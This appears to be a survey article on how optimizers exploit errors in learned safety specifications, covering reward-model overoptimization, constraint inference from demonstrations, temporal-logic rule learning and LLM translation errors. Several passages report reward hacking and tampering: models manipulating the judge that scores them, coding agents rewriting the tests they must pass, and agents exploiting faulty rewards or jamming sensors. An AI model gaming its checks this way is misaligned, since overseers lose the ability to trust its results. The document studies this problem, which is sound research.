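# Overoptimization Against Learned Safety Specifications

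## What it means to optimize against a learned safety specification

A learned safety specification is a rule about which behaviour is allowed, inferred from data such as demonstrations, human judgements or instructions in ordinary language. Engineers learn the rule from data because nobody can write it out in full. An optimizer, which may be a training algorithm or a search procedure, then looks for the most rewarding behaviour the rule permits. Overoptimization happens when the optimizer pursues an imperfect proxy so far that the outcome people cared about gets worse. Researchers have measured this closely for learned reward models, which score a language model's answers, but the evidence for learned safety rules is newer and more disputed.

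Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, tested several methods on Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of control tasks in which a simulated robot earns reward for reaching targets and incurs a cost for hitting obstacles. In the Button task, the average cost of a run may not exceed 40. One method, PPO-BT, was given neither the true cost nor its limit. It learned a substitute cost from comparisons between pairs of runs and from labels marking runs as safe or unsafe, with a limit of 0 on the substitute's scale. The finished policy (the robot's rule for choosing actions) had a learned cost of −0.51, which was within the limit, but its true cost was 50.78. In the Goal task, the learned cost settled at about the limit (0.12, with a spread of 1.36), while the true cost reached 26.97 against an allowed 20. Robots trained on the true cost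 ended at 38.25 in Button and 20.70 in Goal, so the substitute accounts for nearly all of the excess.

A program that knew the true cost supplied the labels without noise, so the labels weren't the problem. The learned cost was also an adequate classifier by the usual measure. On Button it sorted 82% of runs correctly, slightly better than the 80% of the improved model that Li and colleagues propose, whose robot stayed within the true limit at 37.51. They attribute the failure to cascading collisions. One crash leaves the robot in a bad spot and leads to more, so a few runs have enormous costs. The Bradley–Terry model behind PPO-BT, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers one run, learns the order of runs well but estimates the largest costs badly. The limit applies to the average cost, which those few runs dominate. The true cost did level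 off during training, so the result shows a gap between the learned cost and the true cost, but not that the gap widens as the search gets stronger.

### The accepted set and its errors

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) defines the true safety criterion g⋆(x, y) for a request x and an output y as 1 if the output is safe and 0 if it isn't. The system cannot evaluate g⋆, so it uses a learned specification ĝ(x, y), which returns a number between 0 and 1, and a threshold b. The accepted set contains every output with ĝ(x, y) ≥ b. A false acceptance is an output in that set with g⋆(x, y) = 0.

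| | Truly safe (g⋆ = 1) | Truly unsafe (g⋆ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Specification accepts (ĝ ≥ b) | Correct acceptance | False acceptance |
| Specification rejects (ĝ < b) | False rejection | Correct rejection |

The running example in *L*LM* (2024), a method for learning rules from demonstrations with a language model's help, shows how easily a false acceptance can arise. A robot moves on an eight-by-eight grid that includes lava, water, drying and recharging tiles. Its instructions are to avoid lava and eventually reach a recharging tile, but they mistakenly omit the rule that a wet robot must dry off before it recharges. A path that crosses water and then goes straight to a recharging tile therefore satisfies the instructions even though it is unsafe.

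A false rejection only removes options. RLSF, another method in the robot experiments, learned a cost that was far too strict. Its robot was safe but earned a return of only 5.78 in Goal, compared with 23.50 for the robot with the true cost. A false acceptance leaves an unsafe option available, and an optimizer will choose it whenever it yields more reward. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two errors, which is one reason it predicts so little.

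### Three ways to search under a learned rule

In safe reinforcement learning, where a policy improves by trial and error, the usual arrangement is a cost limit. With the true cost c and the true limit d, the problem reads:

maximize E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, r is the reward, γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, and E averages over the runs that the policy produces. Nobody has c or d, so the algorithm solves a different problem:

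maximize E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ ĉ(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ 0

Li and colleagues solve the constrained problem with a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a penalty weight on learned cost. The weight rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under. Where danger and reward go together, this pushes the policy up to the limit, and any underestimate in ĉ causes real violations. Since the limit applies to an average, the accepted set here is a set of policies, and an accepted policy may still produce some terrible runs.

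A second arrangement replaces the cost with a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of states. Formulas are built up from predicates, basic true-or-false statements about a single state, such as "this tile is lava". In linear temporal logic, the most common variety, G stands for "always" and F for "eventually". As *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) spells out, Gφ requires φ to hold at every time step, and Fφ requires it to hold at some point. The grid robot's instructions become:

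- G ¬lava: at every step, the robot is not on a lava tile.
- F recharge: at some step, the robot is on a recharging tile.

Joining them with ∧ ("and") gives the whole task as the robot received it. Small changes to the formula can change what the robot is allowed to do. For example, ¬lava U recharge, where U means "until", requires the robot to reach a charger and stay off lava until then, but allows it to drive into lava afterwards.

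Specialists use "safety" in a narrower sense here. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a safety formula as one whose every violation has a finite witness, meaning a finite stretch of behaviour that proves the violation. G ¬lava (never step on lava) qualifies because a single step onto lava violates it. F recharge (eventually recharge) does not, since the robot could always recharge later. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) describes the contrast as one between something bad never happening and something good happening eventually. The distinction is useful because a simple finite-state machine can detect each violation of a safety formula when it occurs. But the term describes only the form of the rule, so a safety formula can still permit plenty of dangerous behaviour if a clause is missing or the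 lava detector misreads a tile.

Given a formula φ, the goal is usually to maximize Pr(π ⊨ φ), the probability that a run of policy π satisfies φ. *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that follow such formulas, defines an optimal policy this way. *Robust Shielding* instead requires the probability to stay above some threshold p, so the agent can also optimize a separate reward.

Language-model systems often draw N candidate answers, discard those the learned safety model rejects, and return the remaining answer with the highest learned reward, or nothing if none remain. Wachi and colleagues call it safety hacking when the returned answer is unsafe but the safety model accepted it, and they prove that under some conditions this becomes nearly certain as N grows. Their analysis also covers a planner that picks among complete robot trajectories, provided it draws them independently.

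Under a cost limit or a filter, the optimization pressure comes from the reward, and the specification only sets the boundary. When the objective is the probability of satisfying a formula, the search optimizes against the specification directly. That pressure ends once the probability reaches 1, because all runs that satisfy the formula count equally. Much of the later argument depends on how much this ceiling helps.

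### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that even a reliable statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which a metric can diverge from the goal behind it.

- Regressional: the metric is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a good metric also selects for lucky noise. Of a thousand driving plans, the one with the lowest estimated risk is probably one whose risk the model underestimated.
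- Extremal: selection moves into a region where the old relation between metric and goal no longer holds. A robot enters a state that its training data never covered, and its safety model rates a dangerous action as harmless.
- Causal: an intervention changes the metric without the goal, or breaks the link between them. A robot knocks out the contact sensor that counts its collisions.
- Adversarial: another agent with different goals exploits the metric. Someone who wants forbidden instructions rewords the request until the classifier lets the answer through.

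Regressional error is unavoidable with any inexact metric, but it is often mild. If the noise is normally distributed, harder selection still improves the goal, though by less than the metric rises. The effect depends heavily on the shape of the error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a metric that equals the goal plus a discrepancy. It finds that when the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation between metric and goal turns negative among the top scores, so options that score higher there tend to be worse.

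*Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that extremal error is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up. A version of this error occurs in robotics, where some safety filters rely on a world model, a network that predicts what each action will lead to, and override actions with bad predicted outcomes. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes how an optimistic world model predicts benign outcomes for unsafe actions, which delays the override when the robot needs it. According to *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), such a filter may act randomly or overconfidently in unfamiliar states, and may make an unsafe situation worse.

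Omissions from the specification belong here too. *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* (Krakovna and Kumar, 2019) discusses an objective that doesn't depend on whether a vase breaks. Such an objective has many more optimal solutions than the designer intended, and most of them are wrong. The paper classifies this as extremal Goodhart, and the wet robot at the charger fits the same description. It classifies tampering with the feedback or the sensors as causal Goodhart.

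### The reward-model baseline

Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced the standard measurement of overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Detecting a fall in true reward requires measuring it, and human judgements are expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

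They optimized by reinforcement learning and by best-of-N, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured optimization pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy, which here is the language model before optimization. The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under the optimized policy to its probability under the reference policy, averaged over the optimized policy's outputs. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

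For best-of-N the divergence has an exact formula. Rank the reference policy's answers by proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw lands anywhere on that scale with density 1. The best of N draws lands at rank u with density N·uᴺ⁻¹, which piles up near the top. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winners gives

KL = log N − (N−1)/N

For N = 256, log N is 5.545 and (N−1)/N is 0.996, so the divergence is about 4.5 nats. It grows slowly, reaching only 10 nats at N = 60,000. Because the divergence is an average, it can be modest even when rare behaviour changes a lot. An answer that the reference policy produces once in 10,000 draws appears among 256 candidates about 2.5% of the time, and if it has the top score, it is selected every time it appears.

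In the experiments, the gold score first rose with optimization and then fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with two curves:

- best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets the initial gain, and β sets the speed of the decline. On the best-of-N curve, the true reward peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results at N = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to extremal Goodhart, because ordinary regressional error would have slowed the gains without reversing them.

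Two of their findings complicate any simple rule about distance from the reference policy. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for the same amount of optimization, so the same budget in nats allows different amounts of optimization depending on the method. And a KL penalty, the standard way to keep a policy near its reference, worked no better than stopping early, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

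These results concerned GPT-3-era models, and later work has extended them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) found that overoptimization also occurs, and follows the reinforcement-learning curve, in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. Wachi and colleagues describe two results from 2025. Khalaf and co-workers showed that searching harder at inference time can also lower true reward, and Huang and co-workers proposed cautious alternatives to best-of-N whose guarantees, under suitable conditions, still hold as N grows.

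*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how the number of human comparisons limits how far a search can usefully go. In its model, the gain in true reward can never exceed σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}), where K is the KL budget, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread of true rewards and p the share of possible responses relevant to a given prompt. Part of the reason is that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so the data contain nothing about the rest. The useful KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of M, and exceeding it risks overoptimization. Taken at face value, this bound implies that a team limited by its data would need about a trillion comparisons to double the gain attainable with a thousand.

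Their experiments used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best attainable reward closely followed the predicted square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the exact exponent is less certain than the main point that returns to data diminish very fast.

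It is still unclear how the optimized model's own size affects overoptimization. Gao and colleagues (2022) compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found about the same overoptimization in both. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews that comparison alongside two other results. In one, a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized less than a 1-billion-parameter model. In the other, more capable agents often exploited faulty rewards more. Gao and colleagues also considered their models too weak for adversarial Goodhart and advised caution in extrapolating. Later evidence supports that caution. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes models that manipulate the judge scoring them and coding agents that rewrite the tests they are supposed to pass.

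### The disagreement

Researchers disagree about how much of this carries over from reward scores to safety rules, and they disagree most about logical rules. Some argue that logical specifications resist overoptimization because a satisfied formula leaves no higher score to pursue, and because a formula can express order and memory that a reward on single states misses. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2017) argues along these lines that learned Boolean rules combine easily with existing ones and stay robust when the environment changes. Critics reply that the same problem arises when a clause is missing or a predicate misrepresents the world. Wang and colleagues make a parallel point about unit tests and answer checkers, which people often assume to be robust although they check only the final result. A third view is that any learned rule, logical or not, holds up near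 trusted behaviour and fails far from it, so the outcome depends on how far the optimizer goes. This view suggests taking the specification less literally, for instance through quantilization, which picks at random from the better part of a trusted distribution instead of taking the maximum. Krakovna and Kumar list quantilization among the current solutions.

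## How safety specifications are learned and which errors they leave

An engineer can infer a safety rule from a careful operator's behaviour, fit a logical formula to recorded examples, or have a language model translate written instructions. None of these methods recovers the true safety criterion exactly, and their errors are biased in particular directions. For overoptimization, the direction of the bias matters more than the number of errors, because an optimizer can exploit only false acceptances.

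### Inverse constrained reinforcement learning

This method suits cases where the engineer knows the demonstrator's goal but not the demonstrator's constraints. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a cartoon in which an agent is rewarded for reaching a goal quickly and can cross either of two bridges. The lower bridge is shorter, but the expert takes the upper one because, in the real world, there is a lion on the lower bridge. The simulator doesn't include the lion, but anyone who knows the reward can infer from the expert's choice that the lower bridge is off limits, without knowing why.

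Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already turned this inference into a calculation for small worlds with finitely many states. They assume a demonstrator who favours high reward but not perfectly, and who follows a permitted trajectory τ with probability

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

where R(τ) is the trajectory's total reward and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all permitted trajectories. A new constraint removes trajectories from that sum. As long as it removes none of the demonstrations, they become more probable, because fewer rivals share the total. The best constraint is therefore the one that eliminates the most probability without contradicting a demonstration.

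Suppose the route over the lower bridge is worth 5, the upper bridge 3, and a long detour through a swamp −5. The model gives the upper bridge a probability of 11.9%. Forbidding the lower bridge raises that probability to 99.97%. Forbidding the swamp leaves it at 11.9%, because hardly anyone would have gone that way anyway. Even if the swamp is as deadly as the lion, the demonstrations contain almost no evidence of the danger.

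The same thing happened in Scobee and Sastry's own test, on a nine-by-nine grid with 100 demonstrations. The algorithm found other constraints but missed the rule against moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent travelling from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right would almost never make that move anyway.

Their algorithm scores candidate constraints one by one, which is impossible when states are continuous. Anwar and colleagues replace the list of candidates with a neural network ζ(s, a), whose output is close to 1 for an allowed action and close to 0 for a forbidden one. A trajectory's value ζ(τ) is the product over its steps. Training then goes round a loop:

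1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its expected learned cost, 1 − ζ(τ), under a very small budget.
2. Sample trajectories from this policy.
3. Adjust the network so that ζ rises on the demonstrations and falls on the policy's trajectories.
4. Go back to step 1 with the new constraint.

The adjustment in step 3 follows the gradient of the demonstrations' likelihood:

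average over demonstrations of ∇ log ζ(τ) − average over policy samples of ∇ log ζ(τ)

The two averages cancel where the policy already behaves like the expert, but where only the policy goes, the second term remains and lowers ζ. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) illustrate the process on a grid in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The first policy heads straight for the goal, and the learner bans the part of that path that the expert avoided. The second policy takes a new path around the ban, and the learner bans part of that path too. This continues until the policy's path matches the expert's.

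Retraining the policy takes a long time, so Anwar and colleagues update the constraint network several times per policy and reweight the old samples to compensate. They stop updating once the estimated KL divergence between the old policy and the policy implied by the new constraint exceeds a preset limit. Their ablations on a simulated running robot suggest that both the reweighting and the stopping rule matter.

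The loop gives this method an advantage over a reward model finished before optimization begins, because each gap the optimizer finds becomes training data for the next version of the constraint. The final constraint has therefore already withstood a search for loopholes that increase reward.

But that search covered only the states that the training reward led the policies to visit. A state that neither the demonstrators nor any of the policies visited adds nothing to either average, so the network's output there is extrapolated from other states. A different reward may give an optimizer a strong incentive to go there. A stronger optimizer with the same reward may also go there if it finds a high-reward route that the training policies missed because they were too weak. The policies in these experiments were networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, so the search was modest by current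 standards.

#### The preference for few constraints

Scobee and Sastry point out that if any set of state–action pairs may count as a constraint, the rule that maximizes likelihood bans every pair absent from the demonstrations. Such a rule would have few false acceptances, but the robot could do little except replay the demonstrations.

Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one constraint at a time and stopping when the next one improves the fit by less than a chosen threshold. The threshold largely determines which way the rule errs. If it is low, the method adds spurious constraints, especially with fewer than ten demonstrations, and if it is high, the method leaves real hazards permitted. They also tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor, which was represented as a grid of one-foot cells. The algorithm detected the obstacle but left some of its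 cells unmarked and banned three free cells. The banned cells made it unlikely that someone just crossing the room would enter the unmarked ones, but they would not stop a robot that had some reason to stand on the obstacle.

Anwar and colleagues use a regularizer instead, an extra term in the objective that training maximizes:

−δ Σ |1 − ζ(τ)|

The sum runs over the demonstrations and the policy's samples, and δ was 0.5 or 0.6 in the experiments. The term rewards the network for outputs near 1, meaning "allowed", and so penalizes it for forbidding trajectories that the expert or the policy followed. It doesn't count constraints, although Anwar and colleagues describe its effect as choosing the smallest number of constraints that explain the expert's behaviour. If neither the expert nor the policy visits a region, the penalty is the same whether the network allows or forbids entry. A hazard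 that the policy touches only occasionally may stay permitted if banning it improves the likelihood by less than the penalty.

Their main robot experiments were a favourable case, because the reward pulled the robots towards the forbidden region and the loop was therefore bound to explore it. A simulated cheetah-like runner and a four-legged "ant" earned reward for distance covered in either direction, and moving backwards was easier than moving forwards. The true rule forbade going more than three units backwards. From 10 expert runs for the runner and 45 for the ant, the method produced robots that performed about as well as the expert. A simpler baseline, a classifier trained to tell expert trajectories from unconstrained ones, did much worse.

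Learned specifications can also reject safe states. Policies and demonstrators often pass through the same safe states, and Liu and colleagues note that the resulting conflict between the two averages slows training and can lead the network to misclassify some of those states as forbidden. Careless demonstrations can instead lead a method to accept forbidden states as safe. In Scobee and Sastry's version, a single demonstration that breaks a constraint prevents the method from learning that constraint, even if every other demonstrator respected it.

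### Inferring a formula from demonstrations

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* treats the problem as a choice among a fixed list of temporal-logic formulas. Its demonstrator has no separate reward, so the method compares the demonstrator with an agent that acts at random. For each formula φ, the method needs the share of demonstrations that satisfy φ, written φ̄, and the probability that random actions would satisfy it, written φ̃.

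The model assumes that the demonstrator satisfies φ with probability φ̄ and is otherwise as unpredictable as possible. A satisfying demonstration is then φ̄/φ̃ times as likely as it would be under random action, and a violating one is (1 − φ̄)/(1 − φ̃) times as likely. Taking logarithms and averaging over the demonstrations gives each formula a score:

score(φ) = φ̄ ln(φ̄/φ̃) + (1 − φ̄) ln((1 − φ̄)/(1 − φ̃))

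This score is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that comes up heads as often as the demonstrator satisfies the formula φ and one that comes up heads as often as φ would be satisfied by chance. The posterior probability of φ is zero if the demonstrator satisfies φ less often than would happen by chance. Otherwise, it is proportional to exp(n × score), where n is the number of demonstrations.

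When every demonstration satisfies φ, the score per demonstration reduces to ln(1/φ̃), where φ̃ is the probability that random action satisfies φ. If all the demonstrations satisfy two formulas, and random action satisfies the first 10% of the time and the second 50% of the time, then the first formula scores ln 10, or 2.30, per demonstration and the second scores ln 2, or 0.69. Each demonstration multiplies the odds of the first formula over the second by five, so after five demonstrations the first is 3,125 times as probable.

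The stricter formula remains more probable even if one of the five demonstrations violates it while all five satisfy the looser formula. Its score falls to 1.36, but it is still about 28 times as probable as the looser one. This tolerance is useful when demonstrators are sloppy, but it also means that a habit most of them happen to share can be learned as a rule.

#### Why the narrowest formula wins

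The paper's first theorem generalizes the example. Call two formulas nested if every trajectory that satisfies one also satisfies the other. "Never touch water" is nested inside "dry off between touching water and recharging", because a robot that never gets wet can't break the second rule. The theorem says that among nested formulas satisfied by the same demonstrations, the narrowest has the highest score. The proof is short. A narrower formula admits fewer trajectories, so random action meets it less often, and the score rises as φ̃ falls. (The paper prints the inequality in the supporting lemma backwards, but the proof has it the right way round.)

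Within a nested family, the method therefore tends towards false rejection, which is the better error for a safety rule. It recovered the drying rule from five demonstrations in the lava gridworld, but if none of them had touched water, it would have chosen "never touch water" instead.

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, found the same tendency in a physical task. They recorded 71 demonstrations by six people setting a dinner table. The true rules were to keep one's wrists away from a centrepiece, to place the required items, and to put down the large plate, then the small plate, then the bowl. Their method builds a formula by joining clauses with "and". Each added clause doubles the likelihood of every demonstration that satisfies the whole formula, and one violation cancels the support of four such demonstrations. With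 one of the two priors they tried, the top formula included an extra rule that the fork must go down before the spoon. Only four of the 71 demonstrations broke this order, far too few to outweigh the rest, which followed it by coincidence or habit. Shah and colleagues remark that extra ordering rules over-constrain the task without causing incorrect behaviour.

This bias comes from the scoring rule, and a different rule reverses it. In a simulated navigation task, Shah and colleagues replaced the doubling with a likelihood that is the same for all satisfied formulas. The probability then shifted to simple formulas that specified little about the task and would constrain an optimizer far less.

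#### Where the gaps remain

The theorem compares only nested formulas on the list, so false acceptances can still occur in at least two ways. Both matter more as the optimizer gets stronger.

The comparison with random action undervalues rules that only a capable agent would break. If random action already satisfies a rule 99% of the time, each demonstration adds only 0.01 to the rule's score. It then takes about 230 demonstrations to make the rule ten times as probable as the formula that permits everything, compared with four for a rule that random action satisfies half the time. For example, a robot might be able to jam its own collision sensor through a long and precise series of movements. Random action would almost never do this, so demonstrations provide almost no evidence that jamming is forbidden. The narrowest-wins theorem still favours adding the prohibition to a formula that lacks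 it, provided the list contains a formula that combines the two. Otherwise, an unrelated rule with a higher score takes its place. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning compares the demonstrator with a reward maximizer, which is more relevant to overoptimization, but it also finds no constraints on states that its comparison agent doesn't visit.

The predicates set a stricter limit on what can be learned. In the gridworld they were four tile colours: red for lava, blue for water, brown for drying and yellow for recharging. If two trajectories cross the same colours in the same order, every formula built from those colours accepts both or rejects both. If one of them is a demonstration and the other runs over a person's foot, any formula that accepts the demonstration also accepts the accident, however many demonstrations are added. Shah and colleagues likewise assume that the engineer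 supplies all the propositions and a function that computes them from the robot's state.

The grammar, which determines how the predicates may combine, also limits which rules the method can learn. In the gridworld experiment, it allowed a single "always" or "at least once" around a short condition or an implication between two short conditions. This produced 930 candidates after the researchers removed those that nothing could satisfy. That was enough for the drying rule, but a rule with three linked conditions might not be among them, in which case the method returns the best of the wrong formulas without any warning. The small list is also useful, because a grammar rich enough to describe any set of trajectories would include the formula "do exactly what the demonstrators did", and by the theorem the method would choose that formula.

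*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021), a later paper from the same group, replaces the fixed list with a search over finite-state machines of any size. The procedure resembles the loop of inverse constrained reinforcement learning. A planner simulates an agent pursuing the current candidate task, and the method looks for a path whose relabelling as good or bad would make the demonstrations less surprising. For example, if a wet robot goes out of its way to reach a drying tile, the method conjectures that the direct route to the charger is a violation. It then samples a machine consistent with the conjectured labels. To prevent overfitting, it weighs the surprise of the demonstrations against the size of the machine, so a narrower rule must explain enough behaviour to justify its extra states. The engineer no longer has to guess the form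 of the rule in advance, but must still choose the predicates.

### The shortest formula that fits

Another approach is to find the shortest formula that accepts a set of good runs and rejects a set of bad ones. Short formulas are easier to read, and a short formula that fits a lot of data is less likely to fit it by accident. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, adapt this approach to unreliable records, in which a faulty sensor may have changed some values. For each record, they build a group of possible originals that differ from it in at most k true-or-false values. A two-step record of two predicates has five possible originals when k is 1, counting the record itself. The formula must fit at least one member of each group, though a set fraction of the groups, up to 25% in the experiments, may fail.

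Their method generally came closer to the true rules than an existing one that trusts the records, but the results show how shortness goes wrong. X means "at the next step":

| True rule | Learned formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬x₀ (x₀ never happens) | ¬x₀ (x₀ doesn't happen at the first step) | Accepts too much |
| G (x₁ → G x₀) (once x₁ happens, x₀ holds from then on) | G (x₁ → x₀) (x₀ holds whenever x₁ does) | Accepts too much |
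| F x₀ (x₀ happens eventually) | x₀ (x₀ happens at the first step) | Rejects too much |
| G ((hot ∧ occupied) → X cooling) | G (cooling → occupied) | Errs both ways |

A preference for short formulas can make a learned rule too loose, by dropping an "always", or too strict, by dropping an "eventually". Dropping an "always" is a particular problem for safety rules, because so many have the form "never do this". If x₀ stands for lava, the first learned formula allows the robot to drive into lava from the second step onwards.

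The last row comes from a simulated climate-control system. The true rule requires cooling to start when an occupied room gets hot. In three of four tests with corrupted records, the method learned the converse, that cooling may run only in an occupied room. A controller rewarded for saving energy could satisfy the learned rule by never switching the cooling on. Fahim and colleagues call their results preliminary, and the benchmarks are small, with at most three predicates each. Still, all three learning methods in the comparison made the mistake in the third row, so the problem isn't specific to their method.

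### Translation from ordinary language

If people can state the rule in words, a language model can translate it into logic without any demonstrations. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic through Large Language Models*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tested this by giving six models 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each, and checking the resulting 450 formulas by hand. First-try accuracy ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2, and about a quarter of the formulas were wrong. The models date from 2025, so current ones probably do better.

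The kinds of error are more telling than the rate. Newcomb and Ochoa counted 23 formulas that could come out true although the system had violated the requirement, which makes them false acceptances in the strict sense. Another common fault, in 32 formulas, was a missing piece of the requirement. That can err either way, since a lost prohibition permits too much and a lost exception forbids too much. In 29 cases the model had defined a predicate badly. (Some formulas had several faults.)

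The hardest requirement said that an operator may override an automatic mode except under two special conditions. A typical answer was

G ((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p)

where a means that the automatic mode is active, e and h are the special conditions, and p means that the system permits an override. The formula looks sensible, and it does guarantee the override in normal operation. But an implication is true whenever its first part is false. As soon as e or h holds, the formula demands nothing, and the system may permit the override that the requirement was supposed to block. The prohibition would need a clause of its own, such as G ((e ∨ h) → ¬p). Only five of the 30 attempts at this requirement were correct, and four of the six models got it wrong all five times, so asking again or taking a majority vote wouldn't have helped much.

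Length and complexity mattered less for accuracy than one might expect. All 30 attempts succeeded on a requirement that Newcomb and Ochoa had rated hard, because its wording closely followed the structure of the logic. Even in short sentences, the models struggled with permissions, exclusions and differences between roles, which are common in safety rules.

Software can detect some translation errors automatically. *LTLGuard* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) combines small language models with a grammar that keeps the output well formed and a solver that checks for contradictions between rules. On the paper's 70 test sentences, an unaided model with 14 billion parameters produced valid formulas 95.7% of the time and correct ones 68.5% of the time. Some sentences are also ambiguous. "Every request is followed by a grant" could mean a grant at the same step, at the next step or at any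 later step, and under the last reading a controller that benefits from stalling can delay the grant by any number of steps. The solver does little to catch rules that are too loose. It flags two rules that can't both hold, so it may catch a rule that forbids too much, but weakening a rule or leaving out a clause can never create a contradiction.

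## The case that logical specifications resist overoptimization

Defenders of logical specifications argue that a wrong formula gives a strong optimizer less to exploit than a wrong reward function does. Under a reward function, a large enough gain in one place can offset a violation in another, and there is usually no score at which the search is finished. A formula doesn't allow this trade-off, and once a run satisfies it, the optimizer has nothing more to gain.

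### No exchange rate between lava and charging

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* illustrates the first point with the lava gridworld. For this test the researchers removed the water and drying tiles, so the only task was to recharge without touching lava. They inferred a reward for each kind of tile from the demonstrations, using a standard method called maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. With a discount factor of 0.69, an agent that maximizes this reward avoids the lava and recharges. But if only the charging tile in the top left corner is removed, the path with the highest reward runs through lava, even though a safe path to another charger still exists.

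A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose recharging gives a reward of 10, stepping on a lava tile gives a reward of -3, and each step multiplies later rewards by 0.69. One charger is four safe steps away. Another is three steps away if the robot crosses lava on the second step, or eight steps away by a safe detour.

- Near charger, safe path: 10 × 0.69⁴ = 2.27
- Far charger, through lava: 10 × 0.69³ − 3 × 0.69² = 1.86
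- Far charger, safe detour: 10 × 0.69⁸ = 0.51

The robot behaves well as long as the near charger exists. Without it, the lava route scores more than three times as high as the detour. Demonstrations recorded near a convenient charger provide little information about how heavily to penalize lava relative to a long detour, so the learned reward can easily get that ratio wrong. A discount factor of 0.95 would make the detour score higher in this example, 6.63 to 5.87. The paper concedes that a different discount factor can also fix the problem in its own example, but someone would first have to notice the problem and then tune the number by hand.

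The formula G ¬lava ∧ F recharge (never touch lava, and eventually recharge) doesn't require such a ratio. It gives each path a score of 1 if the path satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. A reward function adds the two considerations together, but "and" takes the lower of the two scores, so no amount of charging makes up for a step onto lava.

The same property makes it easy to add rules. In the paper's main experiment, the robot already had this formula and added the drying rule that the algorithm inferred from five demonstrations. The algorithm computed the chance of random success for only 172 of the 930 candidate formulas and finished in about 95 seconds. An agent that satisfies both the old and new formulas must obey both requirements, even after the charger disappears.

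One small gridworld proves very little about logical specifications in general. The comparison is also uneven, because the reward was inferred from demonstrations while the researchers wrote the lava rule by hand. They argue that the formula is robust based on its meaning and report no test of the robot in the changed world. Their argument also requires that some path satisfy the formula, which the paper notes is true here. If every remaining route to a charger crossed lava, all paths would score 0, and the formula would rank staying put no higher than driving into the lava. A designer can fix this by ranking the lava rule above the recharging goal, but must think of it in advance.

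### A learned limit that stopped an exploit

Anwar and colleagues tested whether a learned constraint can stop an agent that has already found a way to cheat. In their LapGridWorld, an agent drives clockwise or anticlockwise around a rectangular track on an 11-by-11 grid and earns 3 points each time it enters a tile marked with a dollar sign. The designers wanted clockwise laps. An agent trained only on the points stepped back and forth over a single dollar tile and earned more than the expert, who drove laps as intended. The researchers then used inverse constrained reinforcement learning to learn a constraint from one expert run of 200 steps. The constraint stopped this behavior, and over five training runs the agent performed about as well as the expert.

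This supports the idea that a hard limit can block an exploit that a reward encourages, but it isn't evidence for logical specifications. The constraint was a small neural network, and a rival method, also using a neural network, did equally well on the track. The two methods differed only in another experiment, in which the researchers transferred constraints learned on the four-legged ant robot to two other robots. The rival method's constraint forbade so much that those robots got less reward than robots trained with no constraint.

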